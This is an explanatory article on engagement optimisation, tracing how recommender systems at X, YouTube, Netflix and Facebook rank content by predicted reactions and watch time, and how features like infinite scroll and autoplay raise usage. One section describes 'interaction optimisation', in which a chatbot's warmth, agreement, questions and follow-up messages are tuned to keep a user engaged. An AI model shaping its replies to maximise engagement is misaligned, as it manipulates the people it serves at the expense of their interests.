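# Engagement optimisation: from ranking content to shaping each user's interaction

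## What engagement optimisation is and how its feedback loop works

Engagement optimisation is the practice of building, tuning or training an online service so that people use it more. Engagement means measured user behaviour, such as clicks, watch time, comments, messages sent and return visits. In the 2000s, the practice developed on websites that counted clicks, and by 2026 it had extended to chatbots that companies train partly on users' reactions. Much of it relies on recommender systems, software that selects and orders items for a user from a large pool. Platforms keep many details of these systems secret, but the basic design is public and much the same across platforms.

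### One visit to a feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published code and notes that describe what happens when a user opens her For You feed (X, 2026). The system fetches her recent history (what she liked, replied to and shared) and the list of accounts she follows. It then gathers candidate posts from a store of recent posts by those accounts and from a search of everyone else's posts. For the search, a model turns her history and each post into separate lists of numbers, and the system keeps the posts whose numbers best match hers. Filters drop duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen and anything from people she has blocked.

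The resulting shortlist is a tiny fraction of the pool. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced an earlier, 2025 version of the code and put the shortlist at about 1,700 posts. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) give about 500 as a typical figure, and Google's *Recommendation systems overview* says YouTube cuts billions of videos down to hundreds or thousands. This first cut has to use little compute, so platforms often make it with a small, rough model and save the more compute-intensive one for the shortlist.

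On X the expensive model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. For every post on the shortlist it predicts 15 probabilities: that she will like the post, reply, repost it, open the author's profile, linger on it and so on, down to the chance that she will mute, block or report the author. A formula then turns the predictions into one number:

score = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the weight the company gives to action i, which is negative for actions such as blocking and reporting. The system lowers the scores of repeat posts by the same author, sorts the posts by score and sends the top ones to her phone, mixed with advertisements.

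The weights can change which post ranks first. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that the 2023 formula gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5, and that the weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply weight to 5. Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like, 2% of a repost and 0.5% of a reply, while post B has a 2% chance of a like, 0.5% of a repost and 1% of a reply. Under the 2023 weights, A scores 0.1375 and B scores 0.150, so B ranks first. If only the reply weight changes, to 5, A scores 0.095 and B scores 0.065, so A ranks first.

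A system's objective is the quantity that its makers build or train it to maximise. The prediction model's objective is accuracy. Engagement becomes the goal only when the company puts the model's predictions into the scoring formula, and Thorburn and colleagues explain that this is what people mean by "optimizing for engagement". They add that no real platform optimises for engagement alone. Scoring formulas also include other terms, such as penalties for probable ad farms or low-quality news.

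### How her response trains the system

A user likes a post, skims ten more, watches a video for forty seconds and closes the app. Each of these actions becomes training data. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes how a system at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, uses such data. One log records what users do, and another records the data the system had about the user and the item at the time. A program joins the two logs into training examples, and a training machine adjusts the model as the examples arrive. Every few minutes, the system sends the updated parts of the model that represent particular users and items to the machines that serve the feed, so a like at the start of a lunch break can change what the user sees before the break ends.

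ByteDance's engineers found that updating the model more often improved its predictions. They measured accuracy as the chance that the model ranks an item the user clicked above one the user did not. On public advertising data, updating every 30 minutes instead of every five hours raised that figure only slightly, from 79.66% to 79.80%. In a live test on one of the company's advertising models, continuous training improved the measure by 14 to 18% over periodic training.

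This creates a feedback loop in which the system's choices shape behaviour, and that behaviour trains its next choices. The system therefore learns only about what it has shown. In *Impatient Bandits*, a paper on podcast recommendations at Spotify, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) treat this as a basic limit on learning. The remedy is to recommend some items whose appeal is still uncertain. The data also reflect both the user's taste and the app's design. Thorburn and colleagues point out that if a company makes the like button bigger, people press it more and each like means less.

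### A/B tests optimise too

An A/B test is a randomised comparison of two versions of a product on live users. Half the sample might get a new ranking formula while the other half keeps the old one. According to *Online Evaluation for Effective Web Service Development* (2018), companies usually compare the versions on a behaviour metric, such as clicks or sessions per user, that they assume correlates with quality.

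*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities, reports that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year. If a company keeps the versions that raise an engagement metric and drops the rest, it is optimising for that metric, even if no engineer wrote it into a formula. If 500 surviving changes each added 0.1% to time spent, they would compound to an increase of about 65%, though real effects overlap and fade, so the true total would probably be lower. Companies can also test parts of a product that no ranking formula affects, such as the size of a button or the timing of a notification. Managers do overrule test results, which are one of several inputs to a launch decision, according to Sigerson and colleagues.

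### What behaviour shows about what people want

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what someone actually wants, such as watch time for satisfaction. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a proxy that failed badly at Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Executives wanted Bing to handle a larger share of all web searches. When its results got worse, queries per user rose sharply because people had to search again to find what they were looking for, so Bing appeared to be doing very well by that measure.

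Most engagement metrics rest on revealed preferences, the wants that observers infer from a user's behaviour. Stated preferences are what she says she wants or values when asked. *Agentic AI* (2026) lists the standard reasons for relying on behaviour, which are decent ones: there is more of it than there are ratings, it avoids the ambiguity of rating scales, and it reflects what people do rather than what they say.

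In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) illustrate the problem with a bowl of potato chips. A party guest empties the bowl, and the host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills it, but the guest was hoping that someone would take it away. In their model of a feed, every user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self's view counts as what the user really wants. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. With probability p, the item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user goes on to the next item whether or not the reflective self wants more.

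Suppose q = 0.9, so the reflective self gets value from 1/(1 − q) = 10 items on average. Each of those items is worth 1.5 to her, and the time she spends on any item would be worth 1 elsewhere. Without an impulsive self, she views 10 items and comes out 5 ahead. With p = 0.8, she stays for another p/(1 − p) = 4 items after she has had enough, so her gain shrinks to 1, even though the increase to 14 items looks like an improvement on a chart of session length. At p = 0.9, the session would run to 19 items and leave her 4 worse off, and a user who expects that stops visiting.

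The platform in this model wants its users to be happy, but it mistakes long sessions for happy ones. Sessions in the model can also grow because q has risen and people are getting more out of them, so session length alone isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

An obvious remedy is to ask viewers what they think. YouTube surveys them, asking them to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Few people answer surveys about every video, so for most viewing YouTube relies on a model's prediction of the rating the viewer would have given.

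### Why fast signals dominate

YouTube's system learns from over 80 billion signals a day. It receives a click within seconds, but the user may not regret that click until hours or days later, and there is usually no button for reporting regret. Even where a button exists, users may not know about it. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) surveyed 300 American users and found that 44% were unaware of YouTube's "Not interested" option. Evidence that a user learned something may appear only months later and outside YouTube, and a change of mind typically isn't logged at all.

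Companies run into the same problem with their own business goals. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) gives the example of a streaming service that tests whether a new algorithm keeps users coming back after 90 days. The service enrols users over twelve weeks and has to decide at a review in month four, when only about a third of them have reached 90 days but first-week engagement is available for everyone. Spotify had a similar problem with new podcasts, which have no 60-day record. Zhang and colleagues built a model that forecasts the 60-day outcome and updates the forecast with each day's listening, and it beat short-term proxies in their experiments. Companies can therefore reduce the problem if they eventually measure the slow outcome.

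Deciding from short tests matters less than one might expect, at least by the companies' own measures. The experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted largely agreed that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run. In 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time.

Many of the exceptions involve the quality of content. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some quality terms from the feed's ranking formula, including those against clickbait and ad farms. After a month these users were more active than others by most metrics, but after two years they were less active. YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos and saw watch time fall by 0.5% after three weeks, then recover and rise above the comparison group's by three months. Most experiments in the industry last two weeks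 or less, so they would probably have given misleading results in both cases. The long-run outcome in all of these examples is still usage, so the 95% at Netflix is reassuring about business forecasts but doesn't show whether people learned anything or regretted staying up to watch.

The speed of a reaction can also matter in the scoring formula. Li and Gao class likes and reposts as instant reactions, and replies and quotes as thoughtful responses. Because the formula adds them all up, enough likes can make up for missing replies. In their data from the 2024 US election, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement on posts linking to low-credibility sources, against 46.4% for high-credibility posts with the same total engagement. When they simulated X's algorithm, changing the weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure, but holding a post back until the model expected some thoughtful responses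 narrowed it significantly. This result comes from a simulation, and replies on X may not take much thought, but neither caveat changes the fact that likes can offset missing replies when the formula adds them together.

### Attention and its price

In 1971 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, used his neighbours' pet rabbits to explain the scarcity of attention that underlies engagement optimisation. The more rabbits there are, the less lettuce there is for each. Information consumes attention in the same way, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). Simon thought that most of the cost of information falls on the person who receives it, such as a newspaper reader, who pays the cover price and also spends hours reading.

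Simon wanted information systems to save people's attention by reducing the time a manager spends receiving information. A free platform that sells advertising has the opposite incentive, because every extra minute people spend on it makes room for more advertisements. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing places feed ranking at the core of Twitter's strategy for making money. Other kinds of income can also depend on usage. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment on a short-video platform, describes three sources of income, including commissions on virtual gifts to live-streamers, that all depend on how much people use the app. The platform sets the weights in its ranking formula according to its business goals.

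However, not every minute of viewing earns the same revenue. YouTube says that many advertisers refuse to appear next to conspiracy theories and similar "borderline" videos, so each view of one is lost revenue. That gives the company a financial reason to demote some content even when people watch it.

Simon also had advice from his father: "Never sign in the presence of a salesman." People often can't refute a fast talker on the spot and find the flaw in the argument the next day. A system that learns from the first few seconds of a user's response captures their reaction before they have had time to find the flaw.

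### Content optimisation and interaction optimisation

Content optimisation means choosing which existing items to show in order to raise engagement. In the For You feed, for example, other people wrote the posts, and the ranking system can only select and order them. If none of those posts would keep the woman on the app, the system can't create one that would.

Interaction optimisation means choosing how a system acts towards one user over time, through its timing, order, wording or persona, to raise that user's engagement. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he is thinking of quitting his job. The reply can be warm or dry, can agree with him or raise doubts, and can end with a question that invites another message. The app might also message him the next morning to ask how things went. A company can tune all of this with familiar tools. Sigerson and colleagues' standard problem is forecasting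 six-month use from a seven-day test of a ranking change, and they note that a similar problem may exist for chatbots, where the change is to the large language model (LLM) or its standing instructions. Feeds and chatbots may not stay separate products for long. Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg saying that Meta is "working on merging LLMs with the recommendation systems" behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

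## From counting clicks to counting watch time, 2005 to 2016

### Predicting ratings

In 2006 Netflix, which then mainly rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could make its film recommendations 10% more accurate. Entrants in the Netflix Prize received about 100 million ratings, each from one to five stars, and had to predict others that Netflix had held back. Netflix scored them by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual ratings. *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* explains that if an algorithm predicts three stars and the customer gives four, the RMSE for that one rating is 1. Netflix's existing system, Cinematch, had an RMSE of about 0.95, so the winner had to reach about 0.86.

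One of the best methods was matrix factorisation, which gives every customer and every film a short list of numbers. To predict a customer's rating of a film, it multiplies their two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If the customer's numbers are 1.5 and 0.5 and the film's are 2 and 1, the predicted rating is 3.5 stars. The program adjusts the numbers until its predictions fit the ratings it already has, and nobody decides in advance what the numbers stand for.

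This method alone reached an RMSE of 0.8914, according to *Big & Personal*, an account of recommendation at Netflix by its employee Amatriain. The rest of the improvement came from blending algorithms. The leading team after a year had put in more than 2,000 hours of work and combined 107 algorithms for a gain of 8.43%. The winners reached 10.06% and submitted 20 minutes before a rival team with a matching score, according to Popular Science's *Netflix Awards $1 Million Prize For Improved Recommendations Engine* (2009).

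Netflix adopted two algorithms from the first year of the Netflix Prize but never used the full winning blend. Its engineers tested some of the new methods and decided that the extra accuracy didn't justify the work of running them. Amatriain calls rating prediction a "proxy question" that Netflix chose because it was easy to score. People also don't rate consistently, which limits how accurate any prediction can be. That limit was fairly close to the prize threshold, which may be why the last fraction of a percent took so long.

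By then Netflix's business had also shifted from DVDs towards streaming. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, explain that when the company posted DVDs, a star rating was the main sign that a customer had watched a film. With streaming, Netflix could record what each customer played, when, on which device and how intensively, as well as which titles they were shown but didn't play. Predicted ratings became one input among many. Amatriain describes a simple version of the system that uses a weighted sum of a film's popularity and the customer's predicted rating, with the weights learned from past behaviour.

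### What viewing can and cannot show

YouTube had less reason than Netflix to keep its star ratings. In 2009 YouTube's *Five Stars Dominate Ratings* showed that the overwhelming majority of its videos had a five-star rating. People rated videos they loved, occasionally rated ones they hated, and didn't bother with the rest. In the post, YouTube questioned how useful the system was and whether thumbs would work better. It soon replaced the stars with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, as eWeek reported. Netflix made the same switch in 2017, and Gruber (2017) defended it against readers who did weigh their star ratings carefully.

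Viewing data, by contrast, is plentiful but hard to interpret. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) showed how to build a television recommender from viewing records alone. Someone who has never watched a show may dislike it or may never have heard of it. When a television stays on one channel, "the viewer might be asleep". More viewing doesn't necessarily mean more liking either, since a person may watch her favourite film once and a merely decent series every week.

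They split each record into two numbers. Preference is 1 if the person has watched any of the show and 0 if she hasn't. Confidence is 1 + 40r, where r is her total viewing time divided by the show's length. A show she has never seen gets a confidence of 1, one she has watched 70% of gets 29, and one she has watched twice gets 81. Training gives more weight to records with higher confidence. Extra viewing therefore raises the confidence that she likes the show, but her preference stays at 1.

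YouTube went on to treat minutes as the thing to increase, which is a much stronger reading of the same kind of data.

### YouTube's change of 2012

When YouTube began building its recommendation system in 2008, it ranked videos by popularity on a single "Trending" page. YouTube says few people watched those videos, and most viewing came from searches and links on other sites. Cristos Goodrow, an engineer who took over search and recommendations in early 2011, said in an interview reposted by VideoNuze that his team then applied machine learning to the recommendations and set it to maximise clicks, and views surged.

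The team then looked at what viewers were doing. A person searching for footage of a recent fight would click on a thumbnail of a punch, find a man in his living room talking about the fight, and try another video, and perhaps another. Each failed attempt added a view, so the system counted it as a success. Bing's executives had made the same mistake with queries per user.

In September 2011 Goodrow emailed YouTube's leaders to propose that, other things being equal, "our goal is to increase [video] watch time". Corby-Tuech, in *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, quotes the email from John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*. YouTube announced the change in March 2012 in *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*, which compared ranking by clicks to recommending a television show because many people had flipped past it while channel surfing. Time watched would become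 the leading indicator for recommendations, although clicks would still count. Creators could make videos of one minute or one hour, as long as viewers stopped "clicking away".

Daily views immediately fell by about 20%. Some creators rang to say something on YouTube was broken, and one told Goodrow he had quit his job to make videos and could no longer pay his mortgage. Goodrow says he swung between pride and panic until the data showed that as many people were visiting as before and that watch time was rising.

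VideoNuze also reports that average watch time reached four minutes by May, up from one minute a year earlier. The rise in total watch time is better evidence that the new ranking worked as intended. If the average means minutes per view, removing short, disappointing views would raise it even if nobody watched any longer. For example, a 20% fall in views with total minutes unchanged would raise it by 25%. That is far short of a fourfold increase, but many other things could have changed over the year.

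### What YouTube told creators

In August 2012, YouTube went further than it had in its March announcement. Suggestions would now favour videos that increased total viewing on the site, counting the next video and "successive views thereafter", according to a post that Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* attributes to Eric Meyerson, YouTube's head of creator marketing communications. Some creators had tried to game the system by shortening their videos so that a larger share of viewers would reach the end. YouTube said this wouldn't help, because it was optimising for how a video contributed to a longer viewing session. It said padding a video wouldn't necessarily help either, since viewers might give up on it.

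The post gave three reasons for the change. Longer viewing suggested that people were happier with what they had found, meant more engaged audiences for creators, and created more chances to earn revenue. Kleinberg and colleagues use their model to warn against assuming the first of these.

In October YouTube extended watch time to its search ranking. According to Efrati's *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts*, YouTube's managers also set a target that autumn of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the existing level and about 20% of the time people spent watching television. In February 2017, Goodrow announced in *You know what's cool?* that viewers had reached the target.

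Watch time was a better proxy than clicks because it is much harder to raise with a false promise. A click measures the appeal of a thumbnail and a title, while watch time depends on what the viewer does after seeing some of the video. But watch time doesn't distinguish an absorbing lecture from a video that keeps someone waiting for a payoff that never comes. PPC Land reports that Todd Beaupré, a YouTube director, gave the second case as a reason not to assume "that all time is valuable". Goodrow has since written about staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube later added satisfaction surveys.

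### How the 2016 model predicts watch time

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, by the Google engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016), is the best public description of a watch-time recommender. The system worked in the usual two stages, a rough search followed by a more careful ranking. Its models had about a billion parameters and were trained on hundreds of billions of examples.

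The first stage turns each video into a list of numbers, as in matrix factorisation, and averages the lists for the videos a user has watched. It does the same for her search terms and adds facts such as her location. A neural network converts all this into a single list that represents her, and the system retrieves the videos whose lists match it best. The engineers got better results when they trained the network to predict the next video a person watched than when they trained it to predict a video hidden at random from her history. The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016) reports their explanation that people usually watch a series in order and often explore a genre by starting with its most popular artists before moving on to smaller niches.

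The second stage ranks the candidates by expected watch time per impression, where an impression is one showing of a video's thumbnail to one user. It uses logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, on top of a neural network. Ordinary logistic regression would estimate the odds of a click (the chance of a click divided by the chance of no click). The engineers changed how much each training example counts, giving an impression without a click a weight of 1 and an impression with a click a weight equal to the number of seconds the user then watched.

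Suppose a video has N impressions and k clicks, and T is the total number of seconds that people watched it. The weighted odds are then

odds = T / (N − k)

The true watch time per impression is T / N, where T is total watch time and N is the number of impressions. The model's learned odds are T / (N − k), where k is the number of impressions that led to a click. If few impressions lead to a click, k is small compared with N and the two values are nearly equal. A method for predicting clicks can therefore predict watch time, and the system can sort videos by the result.

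Take two videos with 1,000 impressions each:

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 100 (10%) | 40 (4%) |
| Watch time per click | 30 seconds | 300 seconds |
| Total watch time | 3,000 seconds | 12,000 seconds |
| True watch time per impression | 3 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Weighted odds | 3,000 / 900 = 3.33 | 12,000 / 960 = 12.5 |

Video A gets more clicks, so a system that maximised clicks would put it first. Video B gets four times as much watch time. The model's estimates are a little too high for both videos, but the order is right.

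The approximation becomes inaccurate when people click often. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, by srome, reports a simulation in which the method was almost exact at a click rate of 0.1%, but at 50% it gave 12.6 seconds when the true figure was 6.3. The error favours videos with high click rates and can change the ranking. A video that half of users click and watch for 10 seconds averages 5 seconds of watch time per impression but scores 10, so it ranks above one that a tenth of users click and watch for a minute, which averages 6 seconds and scores 6.7. This shouldn't matter much on a page where most thumbnails go unclicked.

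A larger limitation is that the model scores each impression separately. YouTube had told creators in 2012 that it cared about the whole session, but expected watch time per impression covers only the video being scored. If a video keeps a viewer for five minutes and then puts her off YouTube for the evening, the score includes those five minutes but not the viewing lost afterwards.

### The like button and infinite scroll

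While engineers changed the ranking, designers were making it easier for users to react to content and keep viewing it. In the summer of 2007, Facebook users could acknowledge a post only by commenting on it. Leah Pearlman, one of the company's three product managers, thought this was inefficient because popular posts collected long strings of one-word comments such as "awesome", according to Fast Company Middle East's *The inside story of how Facebook designed the like button*. Her team began work on an "awesome button".

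Facebook launched the like button on 9 February 2009. Mark Zuckerberg had resisted it for nearly two years because he feared that people who could react so easily would comment and share less, a fear that proved unfounded, according to New Statesman (2015). Facebook didn't invent the idea, as Fortune (2025) notes, and a smaller site called FriendFeed had introduced a "like" in October 2007. As a signal for a recommender, a like falls between a rating and a click. The user means to express an opinion, but does so with one tap and often in front of friends.

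Infinite scroll, which loads more items as the user nears the bottom of a page, has at least two origins. The Institute of Network Cultures' *The User Condition 02* traces the first to Microsoft in 2005. Nick Craswell, Julie Farago and Hugh Williams noticed in records of search sessions that people looking for images often moved on to the next page, so they put the images on one continuous page.

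Aza Raskin developed his own version of infinite scroll in 2006 at the company Humanized. The argument for it was that clicking through to the next page pulls people out of "the world of content" and makes them think about how to get more to read. Matt (2006), in *No more "more" pages?*, credits this argument to Raskin's colleague Atul Varma, who also complained that page numbers are meaningless, so he would struggle to find a good result on page four again. Infinite scroll didn't really solve that problem. A reader commenting on Williams (2012), in *Ideas and Invention (and the story of Bing's Image Search)*, says he hates it because he has to scroll through everything newer to reach posts from a few days ago.

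Raskin now regrets inventing infinite scroll. He estimates that people waste half a million human lifetimes a month scrolling, according to Masters of Scale's *I regret it*. Assuming a 70-year lifetime, that is about 10 billion hours a day, or two hours a day for each of five billion people. The estimate therefore seems to include nearly all the time people spend on feeds. Infinite scroll can be responsible for only some of that time, since people already read long feeds when they had to click for the next page.

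### Autoplay and notifications

Facebook began playing videos automatically in its feed in September 2013. Daily video views there doubled from 4 billion in April 2015 to 8 billion that November, according to Digiday's *The rise (and fall) of autoplay video, in 5 charts*. Facebook was also promoting video heavily in other ways. It counted anything over three seconds as a view, so someone who paused on an autoplaying video while scrolling could add to the total.

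YouTube's version of autoplay starts another video when the current one ends. The company turned it on by default for all desktop users in 2015, choosing the next video partly from the user's viewing history. MarTech's *Autoplay Is Now The Default For YouTube Videos* attributed the change to a desire for more views as Facebook was catching up. Google's *Autoplay videos* now lists the feature as off by default for users aged 13 to 17.

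Autoplay also makes watch time weaker evidence of what a viewer wants. Before autoplay, a viewer had to choose each new video, and her choice was some evidence that she wanted it. With autoplay she has to act to stop, so the sleeping viewer that Hu and colleagues worried about can accumulate hours of watch time. In a University of Chicago study, Netflix users tried turning autoplay off, and about a third planned to keep it off after having more time to consider whether to watch another episode. Others missed it, including one who liked being able to stay in a comfortable bed.

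These features keep people using an app once they have opened it, and push notifications bring them back after they leave. A company's servers send these messages to a phone, where they appear even when the app is closed. Apple opened them to outside developers in 2009, and Google followed on Android in 2010. Until then, most services had to email users or wait for them to return. Push notifications let a company choose when to reach users and test which messages and times brought the most people back.

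### The advice of Fogg and Eyal

*A Behavior Model for Persuasive Design*, published in 2009 by the Stanford behavioural scientist BJ Fogg, was one of two texts that gave designers a vocabulary for increasing engagement. In Fogg's model, people do something only when they have enough motivation, enough ability and a trigger at the same moment. Ability here mostly means ease, which depends on factors including time, money, physical effort and mental effort. Fogg advises designers not to assume that they need to raise motivation, because making the behaviour simpler often works better. The like button fits this advice well because it lets people respond with one tap instead of writing a comment.

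Fogg also separates triggers by what the person lacks. If she is able but unmotivated, the trigger should give her a reason to act. If she is willing but finds the task hard, it should make the task easier. If she is willing and able, a plain reminder is enough. Timing matters in every case, and a prompt to do something she doesn't want to will annoy her.

Nir Eyal's *Hooked* (2014) turned similar ideas into a cycle for building habits. A trigger such as a notification leads to a simple action such as opening the app. The user then gets a variable reward, meaning she can't tell in advance whether she will find, say, a message from a friend or nothing much. Finally, she invests something in the product, for example by following an account or posting a photo, which makes the next visit more rewarding and gives the company a reason to contact her again. After enough cycles, Eyal writes, she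 no longer needs the external trigger, because a feeling such as boredom or loneliness is enough to make her open the app.

Eyal's investment step has a direct counterpart in a recommender, where each follow or like also becomes training data for the next visit. Neither text gives experimental evidence of how much engagement its advice produces. Features such as infinite scroll also came before both texts, so it's hard to say how much influence they had. Their advice is mostly interaction optimisation done by hand, with a designer choosing the timing and the effort required for large groups of users at once.

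Eyal saw that the method could do harm. He tells makers to ask whether they would use the product themselves and whether it materially improves users' lives, and he is most comfortable with products that pass both tests. The tests are a reasonable check on bad intentions, but makers apply them to their own products, and a maker who judges users' lives by their watch time will tend to conclude that the product improves them.

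## Feeds ranked by predicted reactions, 2016 to 2021

YouTube could rank by watch time because almost everything on the site was a video. Facebook and Twitter feeds mixed photos, links, arguments and family news, and people could respond by liking, commenting, sharing or just reading. So Facebook and Twitter had to decide how much each kind of response should count.

### The weighted sum

In 2010 Facebook ordered its News Feed with a formula called EdgeRank. It multiplied the user's closeness to the person posting by a weight for the type of item, and lowered the result as the item aged. Engineers set the weights by hand, so a photo might count for more than text in every user's feed. According to Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), machine learning later replaced EdgeRank. Twitter began ranking its feed in 2016. Instagram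 also adopted ranking, and reported that by 2016 its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds.

The large feeds came to share the kind of formula that X uses, a weighted sum of the user's predicted reactions:

V = w₁ × p(like) + w₂ × p(comment) + w₃ × p(share) + …

*How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021) also describes a final pass in Facebook's version that stopped the feed from showing several videos in a row. If someone rarely took an action, it had little effect on their feed because its predicted probability was close to zero.

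Managers choose the weights applied to the probabilities that machine learning produces. Data can show how often people comment, but how many likes a comment is worth depends on what the company wants from the feed. In July 2020, Facebook was choosing between weights of 0 and 0.5 for the angry emoji. Staff consulted the communications department about which was "more externally defendable", according to an internal document quoted in Metz's CNN article *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*.

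Facebook had strong reasons to keep ranking in some form. In a 2018 internal presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?", an employee reported that usage dropped immediately wherever the company switched ranking off. The employee also thought ranking had changed what it meant to be friends on Facebook. Because a good algorithm hides dull acquaintances, the employee argued, users lose nothing by adding them, and the meaning of adding a friend shifts from "I care about you" to "I might conceivably care about something you share ...". Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin note in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* that colleagues disagreed in the comments.

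### Meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would favour posts that started conversations, especially between friends and family, and give publishers and businesses less space. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, gave the example of a friend asking for advice, and said Facebook would keep demoting "engagement-bait" that goads people into commenting. Mark Zuckerberg cited research finding that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

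Facebook also had a reason it publicised less. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, people were writing fewer posts of their own, and staff feared that users would eventually leave. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) first reported this in the Wall Street Journal, using documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed that year. Both motives can be genuine. An employee in a training video gave both, saying that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

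The new metric was "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Its designers had a little over a month to set the weights. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries, who cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. The team also used results from experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts people would write. The weights therefore partly reflected how well a response encouraged someone to post again. This served Facebook's interest in more posts, but it isn't the same as how much the response meant to anyone.

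According to the December 2017 note that Metz quotes, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text was worth 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30. To count as significant, a comment needed at least five different "tokens", which are roughly words. The Journal reports the same values for these actions, but the two accounts differ on replies to event invitations. Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the users were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

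These points measured interactions after they happened. To rank a post, the system needed predictions of them, and Narayanan's reconstruction applies the weights to predicted probabilities. Take two posts, leaving closeness aside for now:

| | Family photo | Angry post |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like (1 point) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Chance of an emoji reaction (5 points) | 0 | 0.03 |
| Chance of a substantial comment (30 points) | 0.005 | 0.02 |
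| Score | 0.35 | 0.80 |

The user is four times as likely to like the photo, but the angry post ranks first because she is more likely to comment on it, and comments account for 0.60 of its 0.80 points. If the post would only start an argument among strangers, the closeness multiplier lowers its score to 0.24, and it ranks below the photo. Among members of the same group, its score falls to 0.40 and it still ranks above the photo. If her cousin reshares the post and the family starts arguing, the multiplier lowers the score much less.

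Narayanan sees the multiplier as a deliberate attempt to resist engagement optimisation. A model trained on enough behaviour should already account for whether a user reacts more to posts from friends than to posts from brands. Adding a preference for friends by hand gives up some predicted reactions in the hope of better long-term results, which the model can't measure.

MSI worked for a while as a business decision. Tests in August 2018 showed a slower decline in comments and, for the most part, more daily users. The Journal says time spent on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But according to a 2019 research note described by Metz, time spent viewing the News Feed rose. Both could be true, since the News Feed is only part of Facebook. By early 2019, the ranking team had concluded that MSI no longer increased the number of visits.

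### What Facebook's researchers found

Facebook's researchers found some benefits. Posts from close connections were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys during the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook to complain that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many commenters were criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, so Peretti had an interest in getting the change reversed. Facebook's data scientists still took the complaint seriously. They reported in a November memo that the more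 negative the comments on a BuzzFeed post, the more people clicked the link, and found the same pattern for 13 other popular publishers and domains.

European political parties gave Facebook a similar account. In an April 2019 report, two company researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80%. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that has become more negative has reason to blame someone else. Still, researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and the parties were describing something that hurt them too.

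Facebook's researchers also found that misinformation and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshares. The ranking system raised a post's score for "downstream MSI", the comments and shares the post was predicted to get as it passed from one resharer to the next. A post could therefore rank high in a user's feed because of how strangers further down the chain were predicted to react to it.

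The angry emoji drew the most public attention. In 2019 data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political and health misinformation and on "toxic" political posts. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, reported in the Washington Post that Facebook had spent three years promoting some of its worst content. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to the framing and rewrote the story's opening around engineers who had new signals and needed to decide how to weight them. The objection has some force, because all five new emojis had the same weight and people used "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" only 429 million times. At five points each, love earned posts 55 billion points a week and anger about 2 billion. The argument against the weight is that the points for anger went disproportionately to misinformation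 and toxic posts.

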